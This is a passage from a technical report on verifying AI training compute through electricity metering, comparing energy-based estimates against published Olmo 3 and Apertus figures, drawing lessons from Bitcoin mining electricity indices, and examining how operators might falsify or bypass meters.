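Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, inference makes up a quarter of the operations. If the model generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, the ratio is 20 to 6, and inference makes up 77%. Inference probably makes up a larger share of the energy than of the operations, because generating text often leaves the chip idle while data arrives from memory. If each operation used three times as much energy during generation as during training, inference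 would use half the energy in the first case and 91% in the second.

A rule that counts only the updates to the parameters could therefore leave out most of the computation in such a run. If the rule also counts generation, the verifier has to distinguish generation for training from answering users, which involves the same operations on the same chips. The energy is even harder to interpret when a model is being trained to write software. When the model in the tests by Luo and colleagues ran other programs, the two GPUs' combined power fell from about 800 watts to 150 while the CPUs stayed busy. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks would probably include the same drops in GPU power.

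### What a verifier can measure separately

| Load | Best way to find it |
|---|---|
| Chillers, building pumps and lighting | Separate meters |
| Conversion losses before the racks | The difference between meters at either end |
| Storage, network and CPU racks | Rack or panel meters |
| Tenants with their own racks | Rack or panel meters |
| Fans, CPUs and memory inside GPU servers | Estimates from tests on the same model of server |
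| The chips' idle load | An estimated range |
| Work repeated after failures | The operator's logs |
| Inference, experiments and data generation | The operator's word |
| Tenants who share chips | The operator's word |

Each of Meta's main switchboards supplies both computers and cooling equipment, so measuring their electricity use separately requires meters on the panels that feed the racks.

If a verifier confirms that a rack contains only chips built for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia or Groq's chips, they can meter the rack and subtract its electricity use from the data centre's total. GPUs such as the H100 can be used for training or inference. If an operator says that a rack of H100s only answers users, the verifier can meter the rack's electricity use but can't tell from the total whether the claim is true.

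## How close does an energy-based estimate come when the operator is honest?

Testing the method requires a training run for which the developer measured the energy used and published the number of operations, or enough detail to calculate it. Few developers have done both. Many published energy figures are chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) multiplied by an assumed power per chip, so converting them back into operations just reverses that calculation and doesn't test the method.

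### Published energy figures

Meta calculated its figures for the first three generations of Llama models by assuming that the chips drew their full rated power throughout, as Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*.

The energy figure for Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter language model from Switzerland, also rests on an assumption. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 6 million GPU-hours and 5 GWh. The 5 GWh is what 4,096 chips would use in 90 days at 560 watts each. At that power, 6 million GPU-hours would use 3.4 GWh. The 5 GWh is higher because the 90 days is an estimate for a realistic run with overheads, while the GPU-hours leave out failures, downtime and model loading.

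The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, did measure power. *OLMo* (2024) reports 239 MWh for the institute's first 7-billion-parameter models, calculated by reading one server's power every 25 milliseconds and multiplying by the number of servers. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for the next generation. Morrison, Smith and Strubell again measured GPU power at sub-second intervals for Olmo 3, the latest generation. They multiplied the GPUs' energy by 1.74 to cover the other computing equipment, using an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, and by the data centre's PUE of 1.2.

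| Training run | Published energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 162 MWh | Rated power |
| Apertus 70B | 5 GWh | Assumed 560 W per chip |
| OLMo 2 7B | 157 MWh | Measured GPU power on one server, scaled up, plus assumed overhead |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | 304 MWh | Measured GPU power, plus assumed overhead |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 1,423 MWh | Measured GPU power, plus assumed overhead |

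(7B means 7 billion parameters, and pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text.) None of these figures comes from a meter on a building, so we can use the Olmo figures to test the conversion from GPU energy to operations, but not the subtraction of overhead.

### From energy back to operations

The Allen Institute trained both sizes of Olmo 3 on H100s in the same cluster. A verifier could therefore learn the number of operations per joule from the 7B run and use it to estimate the 32B run:

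1. The 32B run's published total is 1,422,705 kWh. Dividing by 1.74 and by 1.2 removes the assumed overhead and leaves 681,000 kWh for the GPUs, or $2.45 \times 10^{12}$ joules.
2. The same division gives 146,000 kWh for the 7B run, or $5.24 \times 10^{11}$ joules.
3. The 7B run used 6 trillion tokens, so it took about $6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (6 \times 10^{12}) = 2.52 \times 10^{23}$ operations.
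4. Dividing operations by joules gives 0.48 trillion operations per joule.
5. At that rate, the 32B run's energy corresponds to $1.18 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

According to the models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32B model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The standard formula converts this to $1.06 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the energy-based estimate is 12% too high.

The count used for comparison isn't exact either. Morrison and colleagues label the same run as 6 trillion tokens, which would make the count $1.15 \times 10^{24}$ operations and the error only 2%. The formula is also approximate. For Apertus it gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and the published count is 7% higher.

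This test is about as easy as it could be. The two runs used the same kind of chip and very similar models, and any consistent sensor bias cancels out, as do repeated operations if both runs repeated the same share of their work.

Calibrating instead on an older run, OLMo 2 7B, gives an estimate that is 17% too low. That model trained in the same cluster on 4 trillion tokens. The 157 MWh figure for its electricity use includes a 20% allowance for overhead, judging by the carbon emissions calculated from it, so its GPUs performed about 0.36 trillion operations per joule. Applying that rate to the Olmo 3 32B run gives $8.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The estimate is low because efficiency changed between runs: operations per joule rose by about a third between the two 7B models, even though both used the same type of chip.

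A verifier without a calibration run might use the H100's datasheet ratio of 1.41 trillion BF16 operations per joule. This would give an estimate of $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than three times the true count, because the 32B run averaged 28% of the chips' BF16 peak while the chips drew 649 watts, or 93% of their rated power.

### The same estimate from outside

Now suppose that a verifier has only a building meter that reads 1,423 MWh, and knows that the building holds H100s. (The 1,423 MWh is a calculated figure, but it can stand in for a reading here.) The estimate is

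$$N = E \times g \times \eta$$

where $E$ is the metered energy, $g$ is the share of it that reaches the GPUs, and $\eta$ is the number of operations per joule at the GPU. The table uses a range for $g$ that runs from a typical air-cooled building to Meta's planned site. The range for $\eta$ is roughly what H100s achieve in BF16 at 20% to 45% of peak.

| | Low | Central | High | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
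| GPUs' share of energy, $g$ | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 (assumed) |
| Trillion operations per joule, $\eta$ | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Operations, $N$ | $6.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.06 \times 10^{24}$ |

The central estimate is only 8% too high, mostly by luck. It underestimates the GPUs' share and overestimates their efficiency, and the two errors nearly cancel.

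The high estimate is 2.8 times the low one, because the ranges multiply. Both unknowns are unlikely to sit at their extremes in the same direction, though. If they are independent, and each is probably within a factor $k$ of its central value, the combined factor is

$$k_N = \exp\sqrt{(\ln k_g)^2 + (\ln k_\eta)^2}$$

Here $k_g$ is about 1.27 and $k_\eta$ about 1.32, so $k_N$ is 1.44 and the likely range is $7.9 \times 10^{23}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{24}$. A building meter's half-percent error doesn't noticeably change this range. The calculation assumes that the errors in the two unknowns are independent, which probably makes the range too narrow. In a cluster whose chips often wait for data, the chips do fewer operations per joule and the fans and CPUs take a larger share of the power, so both unknowns are off in the same direction.

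Attributing the energy to one model is a bigger problem. Development, meaning experiments, failed runs and tests, took 82% of the GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3. Based on the published carbon figures, the H100 cluster used about 10.25 GWh for the whole project, and the 32B pretraining run accounted for 14% of that. A verifier who attributed all 10.25 GWh to one model would estimate between $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The top of that range is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$, although the largest run used about a tenth of that many operations.

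A verifier could correct for development with an industry average. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu (2026), based on financial disclosures, that final training runs take 10–23% of research computing spending at three major AI companies. The top of that range is 2.3 times the bottom. Combined with the 2.8-fold range for overhead and efficiency, this makes the high estimate more than six times the low one.

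### An upper bound

A verifier can use a central estimate to check whether a declared figure is plausible. To rule out a violation, the verifier needs an upper bound on compute, calculated from the best efficiency the operator could have achieved.

If all of the 1,423 MWh reached the H100s and they ran in FP8 at the datasheet ratio of 2.83 trillion operations per joule, they would have performed $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A100s exceeded their datasheet ratio by 65% in 64-bit arithmetic, and allowing the same margin here would raise the upper bound to $2.4 \times 10^{25}$.

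This upper bound is 23 times the true count. It rules out a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run on this electricity, but not a $10^{25}$ FLOP run. Rack meters or reliable evidence of the number format would tighten the bound.

### Stages after pretraining

An energy-based estimate calibrated on pretraining is badly wrong for reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the GPUs generating text drew about 600 watts each. The GPUs updating the model drew 130 to 220 watts each because they spent around three-quarters of the time waiting for that text. GPUs training the model on preferences between pairs of answers drew 272 to 361 watts.

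For the 32B reasoning model, generation and updates together used about 98 MWh, again including assumed overhead. At the 7B pretraining run's rate of operations per unit of energy, the GPUs' share would correspond to $8.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations. But the updates covered 18.7 billion tokens, which requires only about $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Generating those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, brings the total to $4.8 \times 10^{21}$, so the energy-based estimate is still about 17 times too high. The generators may have produced more text than the updates used, which would narrow the gap.

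This stage used less than a tenth as much energy as the 32B model's pretraining, so it would hardly affect an estimate for all of that model's training. But Morrison and colleagues expect reinforcement learning's share to keep growing.

### Predicting power from known work

Predicting energy from a known workload is easier than inferring the workload from energy. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) made such predictions in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation*, where "node" means a server. They combined measurements from one eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published measurements from clusters of up to 64 such servers. The data covered nine training jobs, some for language models and some for image recognition. The most demanding job averaged 7.8 kilowatts per server, 76% of the 10.2-kilowatt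 rating.

They then fitted a curve for a server's average power:

$$\hat{Y} = P_{\text{idle}} + \beta\,\frac{\log x}{\alpha + \log x}$$

Here $x$ is the number of operations per server in one training step, and $P_{\text{idle}}$ is 1.86 kilowatts. The constant $\beta$ is 6.89 kilowatts for language models and 6.28 kilowatts for image networks. The constant $\alpha$, which sets how quickly power levels off, is 5.11.

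Multiplying the model's predicted power by each job's known duration gave energy figures with an average error of 11.5%. Using the GPUs' rated power alone gave an error of 27%, and using the whole server's rating gave 37%. (A figure caption in the same paper lists these two errors as 22% and 42%.) On four jobs not used to fit the model, its error was 5.4%.

Those results are good, but they are for efficient training. Newkirk and colleagues excluded one image-recognition job from the final fit because its GPUs were only 36% utilised, apparently while waiting for data. Some of an operator's real jobs may have similarly low utilisation.

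Using the model in reverse, to estimate work from power, would be much less accurate because power levels off as the work increases. In the measurements, servers training GPT-3 did 41 times as many operations per step as servers fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on an eight-server cluster, but drew almost the same average power (7.67 kilowatts, compared with 7.73 for the Llama servers). A small error in measured power could therefore become a very large error in $x$. When the Llama job ran on 64 servers, average power per server fell to 5.91 kilowatts, even though each server did the same number of operations per step.

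Even a perfect value of $x$ would give only the number of operations in one step. The verifier would still need to know how many steps the servers completed, which an energy total doesn't show.

### Chip-hours, or size and data

A verifier who knows how many chips ran and for how long can estimate training compute without electricity data by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rate of computation. The next table compares the two methods on Olmo 3's 32B pretraining run.

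| Method | Estimate | Compared with $1.06 \times 10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPU energy, calibrated on Olmo 3 7B | $1.18 \times 10^{24}$ | 12% high |
| GPU energy, calibrated on OLMo 2 7B | $8.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 17% low |
| GPU energy, BF16 datasheet ratio | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.3 times |
| Chip-hours, calibrated on Olmo 3 7B | $1.13 \times 10^{24}$ | 7% high |
| Chip-hours, at Meta's 39% of peak | $1.46 \times 10^{24}$ | 38% high |

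Estimating from chip-hours with the same calibration run was slightly more accurate. The 32B run did fewer operations per second on each chip than the 7B run but drew more power, so adding the power readings made the estimate worse. One pair of runs is not enough to show that this is typical.

The main weakness of an estimate based on chip-hours is the assumed computing rate per chip. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apertus trained at about 723 tokens per second per GPU, which is about 325 TFLOP/s per GPU based on the published operation count. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 382 to 415 TFLOP/s per GPU on the same type of chip, but for much smaller models on far fewer GPUs.

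Electricity use is a better measure of compute than chip-hours when chips are paused. During OLMo 2's training, average GPU power fell from over 600 watts to just over 100 whenever the software saved a checkpoint. Chip-hours would include those pauses in full, while the energy total largely leaves them out. But energy can miss changes in speed. Coles and colleagues describe a setting that increased tokens per second within the same power limit by shifting power from the chips' memory to their processing cores.

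If the developer is honest, its own figures for the model's size and training data are the best starting point. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses such figures in the standard formula to compare models' training compute. The formula needs no meter and no assumption about utilisation, and for Apertus it came within 7% of the more detailed count. But it covers only the runs the developer reports. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers abandoned their first attempt at the 8B model and restarted it, partly because their scripts had silently left out much of the English, mathematics and code data. Applying the formula to the finished model misses the computation in the abandoned attempt, but an electricity meter would have recorded the energy that attempt used.

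## What can be learned from estimating cryptocurrency mining by its electricity use?

Researchers have spent more than a decade estimating Bitcoin mining's electricity use from the amount of computation, which is public. An AI verifier has the reverse problem of estimating computation from electricity use.

### A public count of the work

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central operator. People and companies around the world, called miners, run machines that compete to add each new batch of transactions (a block) to a shared record. To win, a miner must find a number that, combined with the block's data and put through a fixed function called SHA-256, gives an output (a hash) below a target. No known method beats guessing, so the machines repeat the same calculation with different numbers until one succeeds. The winner gets new bitcoins and the transaction fees. People call this system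 proof of work because a valid block is evidence that somebody did many calculations.

Bitcoin's software resets the target every 2,016 blocks, so that a new block takes about ten minutes on average. The target, usually expressed as a difficulty $D$, is public, and so are the times of the blocks. Anyone can therefore estimate the total rate of calculation, called the hash rate:

$$H = \frac{D \times 2^{32}}{t}$$

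Here $t$ is the average number of seconds between blocks. At the end of 2024 the hash rate was 795.7 exahashes per second (EH/s), or about $8 \times 10^{20}$ hashes per second, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Miners find blocks at random times, about 144 a day, so a daily estimate of the hash rate has a standard error of about 8%. Averaging over a week cuts that to 3%.

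### From hashes to electricity

The best-known estimate is the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which launched in 2019. It multiplies the hash rate by the energy per hash and by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of mining sites. The energy per hash is the difficult part, because nobody knows exactly which machines miners are running.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* starts from a list of more than 100 mining machines, with the energy each one uses in joules per terahash (a trillion hashes). The centre adjusts the makers' specifications, with help from experts, to reflect real power use. Modern mining machines use chips that can only compute these hashes.

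The index then removes machines that would lose money. It assumes that miners pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and keep a machine running only if its income at least covers its electricity. The most energy a machine can use per hash and still pay for itself is

$$\theta = \frac{\text{daily income of all miners}}{\text{hashes per day} \times \text{price per joule}}$$

At the end of 2024, miners received 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or about 450 a day. At $93,390 each, these were worth $42 million. Miners computed $6.9 \times 10^{13}$ terahashes a day, so they earned about $6.1 \times 10^{-7}$ dollars per terahash. Electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour costs $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ dollars per joule. Dividing the revenue per terahash by the cost per joule gives a threshold of about 44 J/TH, excluding transaction fees. The index smooths this threshold over 14 days because miners don't switch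 off their machines after one unprofitable day.

Three estimates are based on the machines that pass the test. The lower bound assumes that everyone uses the most efficient machine, and the upper bound assumes that everyone uses the least efficient one that is still profitable. The best guess assumes a mix weighted towards newer models. The table shows all three estimates for the end of 2024. It uses 12 J/TH for the most efficient machine and the threshold of 44 J/TH for the least efficient profitable one. The second figure is slightly too high unless a machine was exactly at the threshold.

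| | Energy per terahash | PUE | Power | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 12 J | 1.01 | 9.6 GW | 84 TWh |
| Best guess | 23.7 J | 1.10 | 20.7 GW | 182 TWh |
| Upper bound | 44 J | 1.20 | 42.0 GW | 368 TWh |

The centre's own best guess for that date was 183 TWh. (A terawatt-hour, TWh, is a thousand gigawatt-hours.)

Even though the amount of computation is known to within a few percent, the upper bound on electricity use is more than four times the lower bound. The upper bound is also not a strict limit, because it depends on the assumed electricity price. In a June 2024 survey of miners, the least efficient fleet used 71.4 J/TH. At mining income from the end of 2024, such a fleet would cover its costs only if it paid about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour or less for electricity. The median miner in the survey paid 4.5 cents, so assuming 5 cents is reasonable for the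 industry but not for every miner.

### What the 2023 revision changed

Until August 2023, the index's best guess gave equal weight to every profitable model of mining machine less than five years old. This worked while new machines were so much better than old ones that the old ones soon became unprofitable. In 2021, however, mining became so lucrative that many old models passed the profitability test, and the index counted them as if they were widely used. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, explains why this was implausible. China banned mining in 2021, and miners had so little space that even some new machines sat in warehouses, so they had good reason to use the space they had for their best equipment.

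Neumueller compared the old model with sales by Canaan, one of the three big manufacturers. The model attributed 12% of the hash rate at the end of 2021 to machines released that year, but such machines made up 45% of the computing power Canaan had sold since 2017. He also took the weight of mining equipment imported into the United States, converted it to computing power and scaled it up to the world, which gave 147 EH/s of new capacity between March 2022 and March 2023. The hash rate rose by 131 EH/s over the same period, which suggests that new machines accounted for most of the growth.

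The revised index gives a machine model full weight when it reaches miners, assumed to be two months after release, then lowers the weight in steps of 0.2 to zero after five years. This raised the share of new machines at the end of 2021 to only 21%, less than half of Canaan's figure. Neumueller chose to be cautious because Canaan made less than a fifth of the world's mining machines, and some of those it sold may not have been running yet.

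The revision cut the 2021 estimate from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh and the 2022 estimate from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. Although the hash rate was not in doubt, a poor assumption about hardware alone had made the original 2021 estimate 17% higher than the revised one.

### Checking the index against miners

The June 2024 survey covered 49 companies with 48% of the network's computing power. Weighted by size, their machines averaged 28.2 J/TH, compared with the 25.3 J/TH assumed in the index. The totals for electricity use were still almost the same, at 138.2 TWh from the survey and 137.4 TWh from the index.

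That agreement is partly a coincidence. Multiplying the hash rate at the time, 558.7 EH/s, by 28.2 J/TH gives 138 TWh without adding anything for cooling or other overhead, whereas the index adds 10%. Adding the same 10% to the survey's total would raise it to 152 TWh, about 11% above the index. The unadjusted totals are comparable only if the efficiency figures miners reported already included overhead.

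Earlier surveys by an industry group, the Bitcoin Mining Council, put the average at 40.6 J/TH in June 2022 and 36.9 a year later. The index's estimates were 41.8 and 34.5, so it went from 3% above the miners' figure to 7% below it. By 2024 it was 10% below, so the model may now overestimate how quickly miners replace their machines. The companies that answer the surveys may also be larger or more modern than the rest, which would skew the survey averages. None of these comparisons checks the index's estimate of total electricity use against meter readings.

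The latest Cambridge figure is about 190 TWh a year as of December 2025. It is preliminary and rests mainly on a new survey covering a little more than half of the hash rate. Neumueller presented the survey at a conference, and The Energy Mag, a trade publication, reported the figure in *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, an article written with the help of AI.

### Estimating from miners' income

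The economist Alex de Vries took a different route with his Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index. He ignored the machines and assumed that miners spend 60% of their income on electricity, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour:

$$\text{electricity} = \frac{0.6 \times \text{income}}{\text{price per kilowatt-hour}}$$

Marc Bevand, who developed the approach that the Cambridge index builds on, objected that electricity took between 6.3% and 38.6% of real machines' lifetime income. He also complained that de Vries had changed the income-averaging period from 60 to 439 days, and that this alone had changed the results by a factor of two. In January 2018, de Vries's index was 40.2 TWh a year. Bevand estimated 18.4 TWh from the machines available, with bounds of 14.2 and 27.5 TWh.

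The income formula gives 184 TWh for the end of 2024, almost exactly the Cambridge figure. Miners' income was low relative to their costs at the time, so the formula's assumption that they spend 60% of it on electricity happened to be about right. By Bevand's 2018 numbers, the share should have been 27%. If the price of bitcoin doubles, the formula's estimate of electricity use eventually doubles too, although miners can't double their fleets until manufacturers build the machines.

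### Counting sites instead

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) report *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimates the electricity used by mining in the United States in two ways. The first takes the Cambridge lower and upper bounds for the whole world in 2023, 67 and 240 TWh, and assigns 38% of each to the United States, a share that was two years old when the report was published. This gives 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's electricity use.

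For the second method, the EIA searched company reports, news articles and miners' letters to Congress, and found 137 mining sites. It could establish the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 megawatts. If they ran at 80% of this on average, they used about 70 TWh a year. The same 38% share of Cambridge's best guess for 2023 would be only about 45 TWh. It is hard to say which estimate was closer, because the EIA's 80% was a rough figure from a few sites, and including the other 36 sites would raise its total.

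To settle the question, the EIA obtained emergency approval in January 2024 for a compulsory monthly survey of miners, with the first answers due on 23 February. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) reports that the mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on 22 February, arguing that there was no emergency and that the EIA had skipped the usual public consultation, and that a court blocked the survey the next day. In a settlement on 1 March, the EIA agreed to destroy any answers it had received and to consult the public before trying to collect such data again.

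The EIA has been slower and more careful with data centres in general. EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026, after identifying 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the agency told two senators that it would develop a mandatory survey through public consultation once the pilots ended, no later than 30 September. A verifier that depends on operators' own electricity records would need legal authority that can survive a similar lawsuit.

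### From electricity to hashes

To estimate hashes from a meter reading, as an AI verifier would estimate operations, one divides instead of multiplying:

$$\text{terahashes} = \frac{\text{metered energy in joules}}{\text{PUE} \times \text{joules per terahash}}$$

A mining site that uses 1 GWh, with a PUE of 1.10 and machines that average 23.7 J/TH, computes about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ hashes. If an inspector can read the model numbers on the machines, the main remaining uncertainties are the PUE and whether the miner has changed the machines' speed, which also changes their efficiency. If the inspector knows only that the fleet's efficiency is within the survey's range of 18.0 to 71.4 J/TH and that the PUE is between 1.01 and 1.20, the site could have computed anywhere from $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ to $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ hashes.

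The list of machines also has to be current. Mining's annual electricity use rose by 111% between January 2021 and December 2024, while the hash rate rose by 455%. Applying 2021's average efficiency (63.6 J/TH) to the electricity used at the end of 2024 would give only 37% of the true number of hashes.

The Cambridge totals can't be used to test these calculations, because dividing 183 TWh by the assumed efficiency gives back the hash rate used to estimate it. A test requires one site's meter readings and a separate count of its hashes. Mining pools, which most miners belong to, keep such counts because they divide income according to the work each member does. They measure that work by having members submit near misses as well as winning guesses.

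### What carries over to AI

A verifier who knows which chips are in a building can set usable bounds on computation, as the Cambridge index does for electricity. For a building of H100s training in BF16, the upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of 2.8, compared with 4.7 for a mining site with unknown machines and 25 for AI chips of unknown type and number format. Sales and import records, which revealed the old index's mistake, could also reveal mistakes in a verifier's list of AI chips.

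The profitability test doesn't carry over to AI training. Electricity makes up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs, so its price largely determines which machines they run. An H100 costs about $30,000 but, including its share of the building's overhead, uses about $610 of electricity a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a developer would rarely switch one off to save power. The test also excludes inefficient chips, whereas a verifier's upper bound on compute depends on the most efficient chip, which its maker might not have announced.

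The remaining differences make AI training harder to estimate:

| | Bitcoin mining | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | One fixed function | Many kinds of operation, in several number formats |
| Other uses of the chips | None | Inference, experiments and non-AI work |
| Load | Nearly constant while the machines are on | Varies with the stage of training, waiting and failures |
| Overhead | PUE of about 1.01 to 1.20 | PUE of about 1.05 to 1.8, plus CPUs, storage and networks |
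| Public count of the work | Difficulty and block times | None |

The public count of hashes matters most, because it leaves energy per hash and overhead as the only possible sources of error in the Cambridge index. Even so, two rival estimates on the centre's list, published a month apart in early 2022, were 89 and 117 TWh. An AI verifier also has to estimate the computing work, and has no outside total to compare with the sum of all the sites.

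Electricity used by mining chips can also be attributed to mining without further evidence, but a mining site's total electricity use may include other computing. About 10% of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had already given some of their power to AI or similar computing, and more than 40% of the others were definitely exploring it. At a site that does both, pool records could show how much electricity the hashing needed, but other evidence would be needed to determine what the rest powered.

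## Can an operator falsify the reading or draw power the meter does not see?

Nobody outside an AI company can count its operations the way anyone can estimate Bitcoin's hashes, so a verifier has to rely on the energy reading. There is a good physical reason to think that the reading is hard to fake. Ansari lists "detectable" among the properties that make computation easier to regulate than data or algorithms, because training needs physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power. Step by step, the argument is:

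1. Every operation a chip performs uses energy.
2. That energy has to enter the site from outside.
3. Nearly all of it leaves the site as heat.
4. So a trustworthy meter on every supply records all the energy that went into computing, and the heat gives the verifier a second way to measure it.

Step 1 holds for every chip on the market, although the energy per operation varies and the operator controls much of that variation. (How much work an operator could hide under a correct reading is a separate question.)

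Step 2 follows from the conservation of energy. But the energy can arrive as fuel for a generator, or as electricity that is stored in a battery until the chips run.

Step 3 is very nearly exact. Apart from moving some air and water, a server does no mechanical work, so practically every joule it draws ends up as heat. At a liquid-cooled site, a verifier could measure that heat with a flow meter and two thermometers:

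$$\text{heat removed per second} = \dot{m}\,c\,\Delta T$$

Here $\dot{m}$ is the mass of water flowing per second, $c$ is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (about 4,186 joules), and $\Delta T$ is the water's temperature rise. Removing 10 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 240 kilograms of water a second. If the measured temperature rise is wrong by half a degree, the result is wrong by 5%, about the same error as an uncalibrated on-chip sensor. Heat that leaves in the air is harder to measure.

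The argument can fail at step 4. The reading may come from software that the operator controls, someone may tamper with an outside meter, power may bypass the meter, or the verifier may not know that the site exists.

### Raising a reading is easier than lowering it

An operator can always raise the reading on an accurate meter by wasting power. If a site uses 10 megawatts for its work, adding 2 megawatts of heaters or pointless calculations brings the reading to 12. To lower the reading from 10 to 8, the operator has to do less work or do the same work with 20% less energy, for example by using newer chips or lower voltages.

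This asymmetry helps the verifier when a rule limits computation, because the operator then wants a low reading. A verified shutdown is the clearest case, since there is no legitimate load that could mask computation. But if the operator wastes power while the verifier is measuring how much energy the declared work needs, the verifier will set that figure too high and overlook undeclared work later. The verifier therefore has to control the calibration tests as well as the meter.

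The asymmetry applies only to power that a trustworthy instrument measures. Software can report any number, high or low.

### Readings from the operator's own software

NVIDIA's H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but the operator controls the software that reports them. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter computation on a chip, but also the most vulnerable to a hostile operator, because they are accessible through firmware and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

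One remedy is secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved low-level software. The chip could then sign its readings with a secret key. A valid signature shows that the reading came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't show that the sensor was accurate or that the software was free of flaws.

Such features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020, despite its high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing trust in hardware. Apple's iPhone security has improved over time. Breaking secure boot on an iPhone was common in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without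 an update.

Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a chip they have already made. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the chipmaker and the operator are in the same country, the verifier also has to consider that they might cooperate.

Chip telemetry is still useful as a cross-check. Suppose the chips in a rack report a total of 40 kilowatts, and an outside meter on the rack reads 100. The rack's other equipment would have to account for 60% of the power, well above the usual third to nearly half inside a GPU server, so the chips' figures are probably wrong. If an operator understated the chips' power by less, the discrepancy could pass for normal variation in the other equipment's share.

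### Tampering with an outside meter

An outside meter can come from suppliers the verifier trusts and sit in a tamper-evident case, which shows if anyone has opened it. Baker and colleagues add that both sides should vet the design, but concede that dedicated security devices have a poor record too. Still, makers of an outside meter don't have to trade security against computing speed, and they can fit an improved version without replacing the AI chips.

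Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals and cameras to check that states don't divert nuclear material. The seal only has to make detection likely enough to deter the operator from interfering. A tamper-proof enclosure would have to prevent interference altogether, which is much harder.

For that to work, somebody has to check the seals. Suppose 140 rack meters cover 10,000 GPUs, and the inspectors open a random 20 of them. If the operator has interfered with $k$ meters, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

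$$1 - \binom{140-k}{20} \Big/ \binom{140}{20}$$

If the operator tampers with 14 meters, a tenth of the total, inspectors have a 90% chance of finding at least one broken seal. For a single meter the chance is only 14%, but one meter covers less than 1% of the chips. The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a broken seal and that the operator can't predict which meters they will choose.

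Baker and colleagues propose keeping the meters off the internet to guard the owner against spying and sabotage, but the verifier may then learn of a broken seal only at the next visit. If inspectors come once a year and a forbidden run takes 100 days, the run could be over before they arrive. Cameras would help to show when the tampering happened, but they need protection too.

The enclosure also has to protect everything that affects the reading. A sealed meter isn't secure if the transformers connected to it are unguarded.

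Comparing meters at different points in the building can reveal a false reading or an unmetered load. The panel that feeds a row of racks should read slightly more than the rack meters combined, because the cables lose some power. If the panel reads 1,000 kilowatts and the rack meters add up to 850, either a meter is wrong or something between them is using about 150 kilowatts. An operator would have to falsify the readings at both levels consistently to avoid such a gap, and the false readings would still not match the heat measurement.

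The utility's billing meter is a useful additional check when a government inspects a company. But when one state inspects another, the inspected state may own or control the utility, so the utility's records are only as trustworthy as the state's own declaration.

### Power that bypasses the meter

Even a perfect meter on the grid connection misses power that arrives by another route. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Finding a generator proves little, because data centres normally have enough backup generators to keep running through a grid failure. Many also have two grid connections for the same reason. The verifier therefore needs to know how much power each source supplied.

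The best protection against unmetered power is to put the meters downstream of the point where the supplies join. Electricity from the grid, a generator or a battery usually reaches the racks through the same distribution panels, so meters there record all of it. To bypass them, an operator would have to run separate wiring to the racks or put chips somewhere the inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues point to an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors visit a nuclear facility during construction to check that it matches its plans and has no hidden rooms or pipes. This practice works best for new buildings, because inspectors can see the cables before the walls and floors cover them.

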